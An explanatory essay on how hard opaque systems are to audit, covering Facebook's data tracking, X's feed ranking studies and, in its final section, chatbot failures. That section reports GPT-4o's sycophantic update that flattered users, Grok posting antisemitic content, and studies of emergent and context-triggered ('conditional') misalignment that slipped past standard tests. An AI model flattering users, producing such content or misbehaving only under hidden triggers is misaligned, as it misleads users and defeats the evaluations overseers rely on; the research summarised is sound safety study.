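In March 2022 two Facebook engineers gave evidence in a lawsuit over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy involved in harvesting Facebook users' data. The court had ordered Facebook to hand over the information it held about the people suing it. Facebook supplied mostly what any user could get from its "Download Your Information" tool, and in 2020 the judge ruled that this was not enough.

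That September, after the court unsealed the transcript, The Intercept (2022) reported on the hearing. Daniel Garrie, a court-appointed expert, asked what personal data some 55 of Facebook's subsystems might hold. "I don't believe there's a single person that exists who could answer that question," said Eugene Zarashaw, an engineering director. He added that answering it would take "a significant team effort". He explained that Facebook's engineers rarely drew diagrams of how data moved, and that the code was often its own design document. Finding out what the download tool left out would take even more work than building the tool had. Garrie also asked how to find out which systems held facts Facebook had inferred about people, and Zarashaw did not know.

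Facebook's lawyers had already made a similar argument in a court filing, *6 January 2022 table from Metas lawyers to Special Master* (2022). The filing describes a system that joins records of advertising events, such as clicks, into training data for the models that rank advertisements. The lawyers argued that most such data would not be easy to identify by user.

The Intercept's conclusion that the engineers had described "an unknowable machine" is stronger than Zarashaw's evidence supports. He said that no one person knew the answer and that a team would have to work hard to find it. A Meta spokeswoman similarly said it was no surprise that a single engineer could not say where all user data was. Unlike the halting problem, this question could in principle be answered, because Facebook owns all the code that moves the data. But the code keeps changing, so an answer that takes months to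 find may already be out of date.

Both groups of engineers also had an incentive to make Facebook's data sound hard to track. Facebook was resisting the court's demands, so it benefited if the data seemed hard to find. The engineers who wrote the memo were trying to persuade managers to pay for new systems. Still, company representatives told Motherboard that Facebook did not yet have technical control over every piece of data.

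A Facebook spokesperson told Motherboard that the memo did not describe the company's "extensive processes and controls", so it was "simply inaccurate to conclude that it demonstrates non-compliance" with the law. This is fair, because an engineer who cannot prove that religion never reaches the advertising system has not shown that it does. Johnny Ryan, a privacy campaigner at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, told Motherboard that everything Facebook does with people's data is illegal, but the memo does not support such a broad claim. However, the GDPR also requires companies to be able to demonstrate that they follow its principles, and the spokesperson's reply does little to show that Facebook could.

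### How Policy Zones work

Meta (2024) has since described Privacy Aware Infrastructure, a set of tools that includes Policy Zones, a system for controlling how data moves. Meta says it had previously relied on "point checks", such as a line of code that tests whether a program may use some data, or a list of who may open a table. These control access to the data but not what happens to it afterwards. Data lineage showed engineers where the data went, but they still had to audit many tables one at a time. Policy Zones check each movement of data as it happens and can block it.

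The main rule, according to Meta (2025), is that restrictions on derived data must be at least as strict as those on its sources. Let P(T) be the set of purposes for which programs may use table T. If a program combines tables A and B into a new table C, then

P(C) ⊆ P(A) ∩ P(B)

which means that C can serve only purposes that both A and B allow. If A is for dating and safety, and B is for safety and advertising, then C is only for safety. The system would refuse a program that tried to use C for advertising.

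In Amina's case, engineers would apply Policy Zones in four steps:

1. They label the religion field "dating only", with help from software that looks for sensitive data.
2. They use lineage to find the places her answer might go, including the error log and the training data.
3. They deal with each flow. They label the training data "dating only", because matching is an allowed purpose, and stop the software from writing her religion to the log.
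4. They switch the system from recording violations to blocking them. It then also blocks violations by code that somebody writes later.

Most programs in Meta's data warehouse, where it stores data for analysis and model training, use the query language SQL. Before a query runs, software works out which tables the query will read and write, and checks their labels. The software therefore does not have to interpret 3 as Buddhist. If the query reads a restricted table, the restriction applies to whatever it writes. Similarly, a training program takes on the label of the data it reads and passes that label to the finished model. The restriction covers the whole model, so nobody has to find Amina's religion among the weights.

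Rice's theorem allows a checker like this, which raises some false alarms to avoid missing real violations. But the false alarms are a nuisance. Suppose a program reads the dating profiles to count users in each city. The count doesn't include anyone's religion, but the rule still restricts it and every table derived from it. Meta calls this "label creep". Engineers can "reclassify" such data to stop the label from spreading. The rules for doing so depend on the label, and may require a privacy-preserving calculation or a specialist's review. If the specialist wrongly approves a case, restricted data loses its label and the system will not stop it later.

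### What Meta claims to cover

In July 2025 Meta wrote that Policy Zones controlled access to millions of datasets in its warehouse and analysed tens of millions of data flows a day. That October, in *Scaling Privacy Infrastructure for GenAI Product Innovation*, Meta said it had built its tracking library into "all relevant data systems" and promised "verifiable privacy guarantees".

Meta's engineers have described some gaps. In 2024 some systems did not yet have Policy Zones and still relied on point checks. In July 2025 the software could not fully trace some programs written in general-purpose languages, so Meta kept their data separate. Policy Zones also has two versions, one for the warehouse and one for systems such as web servers, and Meta had a process to ensure that restrictions in one were "eventually" mirrored in the other. In *Purpose Limitation with Policy Zones*, the summary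 of a talk, Diana Marsala lists three designs that Meta adopted because they appeared sound and later had to change. One was to use a single policy for every requirement.

The scheme also depends on the first label being right, just as the proof about CompCert depends on its assumptions. Meta's *Privacy Aware Infrastructure in the AI Native Era* (2026) gives the example of a field called "age", which might hold a person's age or the number of seconds a computer should keep a temporary file. Fixed rules settle about 85% of cases, and a language model handles the rest, which are new or ambiguous. Meta acknowledges that a missed label can leave data unprotected and that the error carries through to every later step. If the classifier mistook Amina's religion for something harmless, Policy Zones could check every flow correctly and still let her answer through to advertising.

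According to Information Age, the engineers who wrote the memo doubted that labeling data would be enough for regulators, and proposed sending all data for the advertising systems through a single entry point. Meta's engineers have improved the labels a great deal since then, but even a very low error rate matters at this scale. If the system checked ten million flows a day and got 99.99% of them right, it would still get 1,000 wrong.

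### Whether anyone outside has checked

No independent test of Policy Zones appears to be public. Meta's *Privacy progress update* mentions internal audits and an independent assessment of its privacy programme, which covers far more than this system. Abhishek Tiwari reviewed the design in *Policy Zones*, but he worked from notes on a talk by two Meta engineers.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes widely available tools that, like Meta's system, use lineage to pass restrictions from original data to everything derived from it. This makes Meta's account of its design more believable, but it is no evidence of how many labels are missing.

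An outside auditor could estimate how many unlabelled tables contain restricted data by picking 3,000 of them at random and tracing by hand where their contents came from. If none contained restricted data, she could be 95% confident, by the same reasoning as the 3/T rule for aircraft, that no more than about one unlabelled table in a thousand did. If there were a million unlabelled tables, about a thousand could still contain restricted data.

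## Twitter's ranking algorithm before and after its code was published

Like Facebook, Twitter orders its main feed by predicting how each user will react to each post. When it introduced this ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of its users on the old feed, which showed the newest posts first. Its researchers later used this group to measure how the ranking affected political posts. In 2023 the company, now called X, began publishing the ranking code, so outsiders have been able to learn about the feed from source code as well as from experiments.

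### The accounts without a ranked feed

Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter*, compared the 1%, which included nearly two million accounts active each day, with another 4% of users who had the normal ranked feed. Suppose that on one day a party's posts reach C people in the chronological group and R people in the ranked group. Because the ranked group is four times as large, the party's *amplification* is

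a = (R / 4C − 1) × 100%

apart from a small correction that prevents division by zero. If the posts reach 1,000 people in the chronological group and 4,000 in the ranked group, amplification is 0%. If they reach 8,000 in the ranked group, it is 100%. A post counted as reaching someone if at least half of it stayed on her screen for half a second.

The researchers studied 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries from 1 April to 15 August 2020. The ranked feed amplified every major party, some by more than 200%. In the United States, Japan, Britain, France, Spain and Canada, it amplified the largest mainstream party of the right more than its counterpart on the left. The gap was widest in Canada (167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals) and Britain (176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour). In Germany the difference was too small to rule out chance. Far-left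 and far-right parties generally got less amplification than moderate ones.

When Huszár and colleagues looked at politicians one at a time, however, they found no significant link between amplification and party. Both results can be true because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose two parties have two politicians each, and the chronological and ranked groups have the same number of users. Each politician reaches 10 people in the chronological group and 20 in the ranked group, so each has an amplification of 100%. In the chronological group, no two politicians reach the same person, so each party reaches 20 people. In the ranked group, party A's politicians both reach the same 20 people, while party B's reach 40 different people, so party A's amplification is 0% and party B's is 100%. The right's advantage was therefore in how many people a whole party reached, and a typical right-wing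 politician did not necessarily benefit.

The researchers also studied links to American news sites, but the results depended on who had rated the sites' politics. With one company's ratings, the feed amplified partisan sources more than centrist ones, and the right slightly more than the left. With another company's ratings, the clearest result was that the feed amplified partisan left-wing sources relatively little.

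### What Twitter could not explain

Twitter announced the results and admitted that it did not know why its feed amplified some politicians more, even though it had all the code, the trained networks and records of what users did. It wrote that why this happened was "a significantly more difficult question to answer" because the pattern came from interactions between people and the platform.

Huszár and colleagues suggest that the differences in amplification might come from how parties use Twitter. For example, a party whose members post all day already reaches many people in a chronological feed, so ranking adds less. A party whose members post rarely but get many replies could gain far more from ranking. The code could treat both parties identically and still amplify them by different amounts.

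Twitter wrote that amplification is a problem if it comes from how the algorithm is built rather than from how people interact with it. This distinction is hard to apply to a network that learned from those interactions. If right-wing posts drew more replies and the network learned to predict replies, both the design and the users' behaviour would cause the amplification.

The experiment also had two weaknesses. People in the chronological group still saw posts that others had shared after finding them in ranked feeds, so the ranking affected both groups. The researchers thought this probably made the measured differences too small. Twitter's engineers had also used earlier results from the same experiment to improve the ranking, so the experiment helped change the feed they were testing.

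### What the 2023 release contained

Twitter published much of its code on 31 March 2023, five months after Elon Musk bought the company. Musk's "acid test", quoted in Gorilla Sun's *Everything We Learned About the Twitter Algorithm So Far*, was whether independent outsiders could determine "with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users".

In an accompanying article, Twitter explained that the system first gathered about 1,500 candidate posts for a user. A neural network with about 48 million weights then scored them. Twitter trained this network continuously on users' likes, reposts and replies.

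According to Twitter, the release left out those weights and the data that produced them. It also left out the code for recommending advertisements and any code that might endanger users' safety or privacy, or help people abuse the site. Messing, who reviewed the release in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, called it "highly redacted", although he saw no sign that the published parts were fake.

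In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan found it very useful that the release included the formula for how much each kind of engagement counts. No major platform had published its formula before, he wrote, although Facebook's had leaked. Twitter's formula was also a weighted sum, but the code did not include its coefficients (the points for each action). Engineers adjusted them so often that they stored them elsewhere, so Twitter had to publish them separately and had already updated them once by the time Narayanan wrote.

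### What X has published since

X replaced this system with one based on Grok, a language model from Musk's company xAI. On 10 January 2026, Musk promised to publish the new code within seven days and again every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's Algorithm Source Code Drops* (2026). The first release came on 20 January.

X (2026) wrote in its notes for a release on 15 May that it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". Programmers no longer tell the system which features of a post matter. A network called Phoenix uses what a user has liked, replied to and shared to predict the chance that she will take each of 15 actions on a new post. For four of these actions, such as blocking the author, a higher chance lowers the post's score. The release also included a small trained version of Phoenix, so outsiders could run the whole process for the first time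 without training a network themselves.

The Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* noted that a Grok-era release did not appear to include the coefficients. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), published on a Russian security site, reported that X released the live system's coefficients on 13 August 2026 and that copying a post's link counts 40 times as much as liking it. According to Pensler's *Auf GitHub*, the August code also includes the filters for problematic content. Antipov lists Phoenix among the contents too, but X had already published a miniature Phoenix in May, so this listing does not show that the full trained network is public.

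On 15 July, Musk said that X would publish all its code after a security review and would invite outsiders to check that the live system matched the published code (TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026)).

### Why the code and the coefficients are not enough

Suppose an outsider knows that a like counts 1 and a copied link counts 40, and wants to work out which of two posts a user will see first. The table gives invented predictions and leaves out all other actions.

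| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a copied link | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holiday photo | 20% | 0.1% | 0.24 |
| Train timetable | 5% | 0.6% | 0.29 |

The timetable comes first. If the network had put the chance of someone copying the timetable's link at 0.4%, its score would have been 0.21 and the photo would have come first. The order depends on a difference of 0.2 percentage points in that probability. The network's weights determine the probability, so someone with only the code and the coefficients cannot calculate it.

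An engineer could train her own network with the published code, but she would need X's data. Narayanan points out that data matters much more than code here. Networks trained on the same data with different algorithms usually behave more alike than networks trained on different data with the same algorithm. He also thinks platforms generally cannot release the trained networks or the data without violating users' privacy.

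Even with the trained network, she would need the user's history and the posts available at that moment. She could then reproduce that user's feed by running the system, which would meet Musk's test for one user at one time.

Twitter's published code does not show how many people a post will reach. The code released in 2023 showed that the system multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but Narayanan warned that this did not mean two to four times as many readers. Suppose a user reads only the top 50 posts. Doubling the score of a post already in first place does not change its position, while doubling the score of the post in 60th place may bring it into view. If the user then shares that post, the user's followers may see it, and the neural network will learn from their reactions. The final effect on readership could be smaller than twofold or larger than fourfold,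 and only Twitter could have measured it.

### Eight copies of the same music market

A well-known experiment shows how much of this uncertainty comes from people influencing one another. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts built a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download those they liked. They randomly assigned visitors to an independent group or to one of eight separate "worlds". The independent group saw only the names of the songs and bands, while visitors to a world also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song.

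Every world had the same songs, software and sort of visitors, and every download count started at zero. Yet different songs became hits in different worlds. The most popular songs in the independent group rarely did badly and the least popular rarely did well, but almost anything could happen to the rest. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown" by the band 52metro, which came 26th in the independent group, first in one world and 40th in another. When the researchers made popularity more visible by listing songs in order of downloads, the hits became bigger and harder to predict.

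A known rule can have this effect in a simple model where two equally good songs start with one download each. Each new listener downloads one song, with a probability equal to that song's share of the downloads so far. After 1,000 listeners, every possible split of the new downloads, from 0–1,000 to 1,000–0, is equally likely, so there is about a 20% chance that one song has received at least 90% of them. Someone who knows the rule can calculate these odds but cannot tell which song will win, because that depends largely on which song the first few listeners happen to download.

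Narayanan makes a similar argument in his longer essay *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). He describes platforms as complex systems whose behaviour comes from the interaction of users, authors and software, and in which nobody can reliably predict which posts will go viral. On this view, publishing more code would not remove the uncertainty. A post may disappear if the first ten people to see it are busy, and engineers cannot tell from X's code whether they will be.

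This argument applies more to individual posts than to averages. The researchers at Twitter found that the difference ran in the same direction in six countries over several months, though they could not have predicted which politician's joke would spread on a given day. Likewise, averaging over many worlds in the model gives each song half the downloads.

Twitter also lacks separate worlds like those in Music Lab, where nobody in one world could see another world's counts. That separation let the researchers measure how much the results varied by chance. On Twitter, people in the chronological group read posts by people in the ranked group, and nobody can rerun 2020 to see whether the same politicians would become popular again.

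### Audits from outside the company

Researchers can compare Twitter's ranked and chronological feeds without the company's help. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Smitha Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users about posts from both of their own feeds. Posts in the ranked feed expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average ranked post would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. For political posts alone, the difference was 0.75 standard deviations. The ranked posts were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side (0.24 standard deviations each), and they made readers feel worse about their political opponents (0.17).

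Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm had chosen for them. When Milli and colleagues instead ordered posts by what users said they wanted to see, the posts expressed less anger and hostility, but users may also have seen more posts from their own side. The audit covers only what people saw and how they felt about it just afterwards, so it cannot show whether the feed changed their opinions.

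*Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, another outside study, used data from volunteers. For 51 participants on the far left, the ranking amplified posts from far-left accounts they followed by 21.8%, with a 95% range from 5% to 43%. It appeared to reduce posts from right-leaning accounts by 11.2%, but the 95% range for that estimate included zero. These results are compatible with the advantage that Twitter's own researchers found for the right, because a feed can show left-wing users more left-wing posts and still increase the total audience of right-wing parties.

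### A randomised experiment on X

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested whether the feed changes opinions. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned active American users to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. They did not need X's cooperation because users could already switch between the two. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed before the experiment and 3,759 the ranked one. This let the researchers measure the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from the effect of switching it off.

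The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between people who switched and similar people who stayed on their old feed.

| Outcome | Switched the algorithm on | Switched it off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Does not have a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
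| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

None of the changes in the right-hand column was statistically significant. Neither switch affected which party people supported or how much they disliked the other one.

Gauthier and colleagues think the columns differ because people using the ranked feed start following accounts it shows them, especially those of conservative activists, and still see those accounts if they later switch to the chronological feed. The list of followed accounts is part of the system's state, and switching the algorithm off does not restore the earlier list. This could also explain why the Facebook experiments during the 2020 election, which only switched ranking off, found no change in political attitudes.

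For the people in the study, there is fairly strong evidence that switching the ranking algorithm off does not undo the effect of switching it on. On an index of all the political questions, switching it on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off moved them 0.02 in the same direction, with a 95% range of roughly −0.03 to 0.06 based on the published figures, which excludes a reversal of 0.12. But the two groups started with different feeds. Those who switched the algorithm on had previously chosen the chronological feed, which was not the default, and they may react differently to ranked posts for reasons the survey did not measure. The effect also seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to be sure.

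The researchers also collected the first 100 posts in some participants' chronological and ranked feeds. Posts from news organisations fell from 26.7% of the chronological feed to 11.3% of the ranked one, while political activists' posts rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. Conservative posts rose from 14.6% to 17.1% and liberal posts from 32.0% to 33.0%. An outsider could not have worked out any of these numbers from the code Twitter had published a few months earlier.

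Gauthier and colleagues also cite a recent study that used a browser extension to reorder posts in X's ranked feed. The extension moved posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party up or down, and this changed how people felt about their political opponents. This method lets researchers test a ranking that the platform does not offer, but only on people who install the extension.

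### Reading the code and testing the feed

An experiment can show that a feed has an effect without showing which part of the system causes it. Milli and colleagues found that the ranked feed amplified Musk's posts far more than anyone else's. The technology newsletter Platformer had alleged that Twitter's engineers wrote special code to promote his posts, which he denied. The audit is consistent with the allegation, but Musk was also one of the most famous people on the site, and the ordinary rules might have amplified his posts heavily anyway. Someone with access to all the code running at the time could have looked for a special rule.

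Reading code can also support guarantees that experiments cannot. X's system has a filter that removes posts by authors the user has blocked. A programmer who checks the filter might prove that it works for every user and every post, which no number of test feeds could show. Published documents can also reveal a design change before anyone measures its effects. In 2023 Narayanan was glad that Twitter's formula did not appear to predict how long users would pause over a post, because people often stare at things they would never choose to share. By May 2026, X's list of what Phoenix predicts included the length of these pauses.

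But such conclusions hold only if the published code is the code that X runs. The outside check Musk promised would address this, though it would have to be repeated whenever X changed the system. Experimental results also go out of date when the system changes. Participants in the 2023 experiment used a ranking system that X has since replaced, so the results are only indirect evidence about the feed in 2026.

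An auditor could learn more by combining the two methods. For example, she could find out what the extra points for copied links do by reading the coefficient in the code, asking X to lower it for a random group of users, and measuring what they see. Like Facebook's A/B tests, this would not show how authors respond. Even a comparison between whole countries could mislead her, because a few posts that became popular by chance might make the countries differ.

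## Chatbots that changed after small updates

X's engineers can read the coefficients in their ranking formula but not the rules learned by the network behind it. In a chatbot, such a network produces nearly everything the user sees. In 2025, OpenAI and xAI each made a seemingly modest change to a chatbot. OpenAI's chatbot began to flatter its users, and xAI's posted extremist content.

### How training sets a model's behaviour

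A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Suppose it receives "The capital of France is" and gives "Paris" a probability of 20%. The training software calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would make "Paris" more or less likely, then changes the weight by a tiny amount to make "Paris" more likely. It repeats this over a huge amount of text. Developers then usually *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

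As with the bank's fraud detector, no line of code specifies how a chatbot will answer a given question, such as whether a user's poem is any good. An engineer can change a cash machine's withdrawal limit by editing one number and leave everything else alone. A chatbot uses many of the same weights for answers about France, poetry and medicine, so training that changes one kind of answer can change the others too.

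Engineers also cannot predict a chatbot's behaviour from its training data alone, because different behaviours can fit the same examples. Suppose a bank fine-tunes a chatbot on 1,000 customers' questions, and the right answer to each happens to be yes. A model that works out each answer and a model that agrees with everybody would both get all 1,000 right. Their answers would differ only on questions outside the examples, so the bank cannot tell from the examples which model it has.

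### The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which AI researchers call *sycophancy*. A week later, the company described what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

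For each update of this kind, OpenAI fine-tunes a model on examples of ideal answers and then uses *reinforcement learning*. The model writes answers to a prompt, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several *reward signals*, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

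Suppose a user plans to spend his savings on a stall that sells hot soup on the beach. The table gives invented scores for two possible replies.

| Reply | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total if thumbs count for 40% | Total if thumbs count for 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Try it for a weekend first" | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| "What a brilliant idea!" | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

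Training favours the cautious reply at 40% and the flattering one at 50%. It repeats such comparisons over many prompts, so a small change in the scoring can add up to a large change in behaviour.

OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The changes included new ways of using memory (what ChatGPT stores about a user) and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company called this explanation an early assessment and published no figures that would let outsiders check how much each change contributed.

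OpenAI's standard evaluations of the combined model, which cover subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small share of users who received the new version seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly named sycophancy as the problem.

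OpenAI had to choose between encouraging A/B test results and the vague unease of a few people. It launched the model because users had responded well, and it later called this the wrong decision. The results were weaker evidence than they looked. The test measured approval through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, how much people used the model, and which answers they preferred side by side, so a model that had learned to earn approval would do well on it.

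Existing knowledge was enough to find the problem. OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave already discouraged sycophancy, staff had discussed the risk for some time, and other teams were researching related behaviour. But the company did not require models to pass a sycophancy test before release. An evaluator could have asked the old and new versions to assess a hundred bad business plans and counted how often each version praised them. OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results are good.

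By Sunday 27 April the problem was obvious. Late that night OpenAI reduced some of the harm by changing the *system prompt*, the written instructions that a developer puts before the user's conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The engineers who corrected the Mars lander's software only had to add one line of code, but OpenAI had no faulty line to correct, so it went back to the old weights.

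The company's first explanation was that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, according to a post on its user forum that quotes the explanation under the title *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). A compliment that pleases someone today may be useless to them by next month, and a test that lasts a few days can't measure that, even if many users take part.

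### Grok's sixteen hours

Grok, xAI's chatbot, has an account on X that replies to people's posts. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. xAI traced this to an update on 7 July that had accidentally restored old instructions. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update was live for 16 hours before xAI suspended the account's replies.

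Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, reproduced the three instructions that xAI blamed. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another was to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in the reply. The third was to reply like a human and be engaging. None of these mentions Jews or Hitler, and a social media manager might give a new employee all three. But a chatbot that matches the tone of a cheerful post may also match the tone of a hateful one.

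xAI's engineers had the instructions and the model, and they still had to experiment to find out which lines were responsible. They ran what they called "multiple ablations", which means removing parts of a system to see what changes.

*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) points to a different change. The article, written for the fact-checking site PolitiFact before xAI gave its full explanation, reports that xAI had updated Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend to say that it should "not shy away" from politically incorrect claims. Both changes may have contributed. If the public one did, xAI's account of an accident with old code is incomplete, because the company made that change on purpose. Elon Musk gave another reason at the time, that Grok had been too willing to do what users asked.

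xAI also wrote, in a passage that Wccftech quotes, that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". That is fair if it means that the weights had not changed. But a chatbot's output depends on its instructions and its weights together, and later experiments on another model suggest that similar instructions can be harmless with one set of weights and harmful with another.

### Insecure code and unrelated answers

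OpenAI and xAI investigated their own failures and published only part of what they found. Academic researchers have since shown in controlled experiments that a narrow change in training can have broad effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for ordinary computer code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. The researchers then asked the models questions unrelated to code, such as how to make a quick buck. Some answers praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or lied about facts.

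They called this *emergent misalignment*. A model is misaligned if it pursues harmful or deceptive goals that its developers did not intend, and "emergent" refers mainly to the surprising spread from code to everything else. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, report the original rates of misaligned answers as roughly 20% for GPT-4o, about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model that specialises in code. Their own repeat of the experiment on the Qwen model gave 6.6%, with a 95% range of 4.3% to 10.1%. These percentages leave out incoherent answers. As a share of all answers, their own figure was 4.8%.

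To find the cause, Betley and colleagues compared three sets of training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe them as follows:

| Training data | What the user asks for | What the assistant writes | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insecure | Ordinary code | Code with security holes | Frequent in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 |
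| Secure | The same code | Safe code | Almost none |
| Educational | Insecure code, for example for a class | The same code with security holes | Almost none |

The secure data show that not all fine-tuning on code has this effect. The educational data contain the same insecure code, so the code alone does not seem to be enough. But the requests differ, so the assistant does what the user wants in the educational data, whereas in the insecure data it gives her something dangerous without telling her. Betley and colleagues suggested that the model learns something more general from the insecure data because malice is a natural explanation for the assistant's behavior there.

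Researchers at OpenAI found the same effect with bad advice. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues generated 6,000 requests in each of eight subjects, including law, health and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers to them. When they asked the model trained on bad car advice for ten quick ways to make money, its list included robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice, which a person checking the data is more likely to miss, caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice.

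*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that the effect appeared consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. But Drake and Eberstadt found it in a model with 32 billion weights, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports it in all four models tested, with three different sets of bad advice. The studies used different data and training methods, so their rates are hard to compare. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) also reports that two models with the same overall rate can misbehave in different ways.

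### What changes inside the model

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in the numbers GPT-4o computes as it writes. They trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks these numbers down into separate features, only a few of which are active at once. They searched the 2.1 million features for those that became more active after fine-tuning on bad data, then tested what each of these did.

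The most important feature is most active on text in which morally dubious characters speak, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". When they turned it up in the original GPT-4o, the model gave misaligned answers. When they turned it down in the fine-tuned models, misalignment fell. These interventions are better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed one thing inside the model and then saw its behaviour change. Several related features had to do with sarcasm.

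One explanation is that GPT-4o learned from its original training text to imitate many kinds of people, including villains. Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code then has to make such code more likely. It could do this by adjusting the weights that deal with code, or by strengthening the imitation of a villain, who would also write insecure code. The second route needs only a small change, but it also makes the model behave like a villain in other ways, such as recommending bank robbery. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. They searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found many stories about villains and domination.

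*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead attributes broad misalignment to narrow fine-tuning wearing away a model's earlier safety training. Two results count against this. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment on a version of GPT-4o without that training, and it became broadly misaligned too. Drake and Eberstadt found that fine-tuning on secure and insecure code moved their models about equally far back towards their state before safety training, but only the insecure code made any of them broadly misaligned.

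Drake and Eberstadt also found that the training method matters. Many developers save money by using *low-rank adaptation*, which limits the changes in the weights to a small number of patterns. That number is called the rank. When they trained a 32-billion-weight model on insecure code with a rank of 1, 10.4% of its answers were misaligned. At a rank of 64 the figure was 1.3%, and when they let all the weights change freely it was about 0.3%. They think that a low-rank update relies on the existing villain, while a larger one can learn insecure coding as a separate skill. But the result for code did not hold for harmful medical advice, where changing all the weights freely still gave about 22%.

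### Repairs that work only on the usual questions

Emergent misalignment seems easy to reverse or avoid. Wang and colleagues further trained a GPT-4o model, previously trained on insecure code, on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models usually learn the narrow task before they become misaligned, so in most cases a developer can avoid the problem by stopping training early and still keep more than 90% of the performance on that task.

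Some of these fixes may be less complete than they look. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. When the researchers changed the setting of the prompt "I feel bored" from a road trip to a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned. They call this *conditional misalignment*.

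The researchers found the same pattern when they trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, with insecure code making up only a fifth of the examples. Both models looked fine on the standard questions. But when they were told to format their answers as a piece of text in the programming language Python, which resembled the insecure examples, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. Training on 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code worked much better, but 0.41% of GPT-4o's answers were still misaligned with the same instruction, about ten times the rate without it.

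A tester who does not know about the poisonous fish has no reason to ask about fishing trips. Similarly, nobody at Airbus thought to test the A330's software with two spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

The educational data also had a hidden effect. When Dubiński and colleagues put the test questions in a classroom setting, 7.1% of the answers from GPT-4.1 models trained on those data were misaligned. The effect was very small in GPT-4o. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports a similar result with a prompt about teaching a cybersecurity class. The original comparison still shows that the user's request affects what the model learns, but in GPT-4.1 a harmless reason for the insecure code limited the misalignment to certain contexts rather than preventing it.

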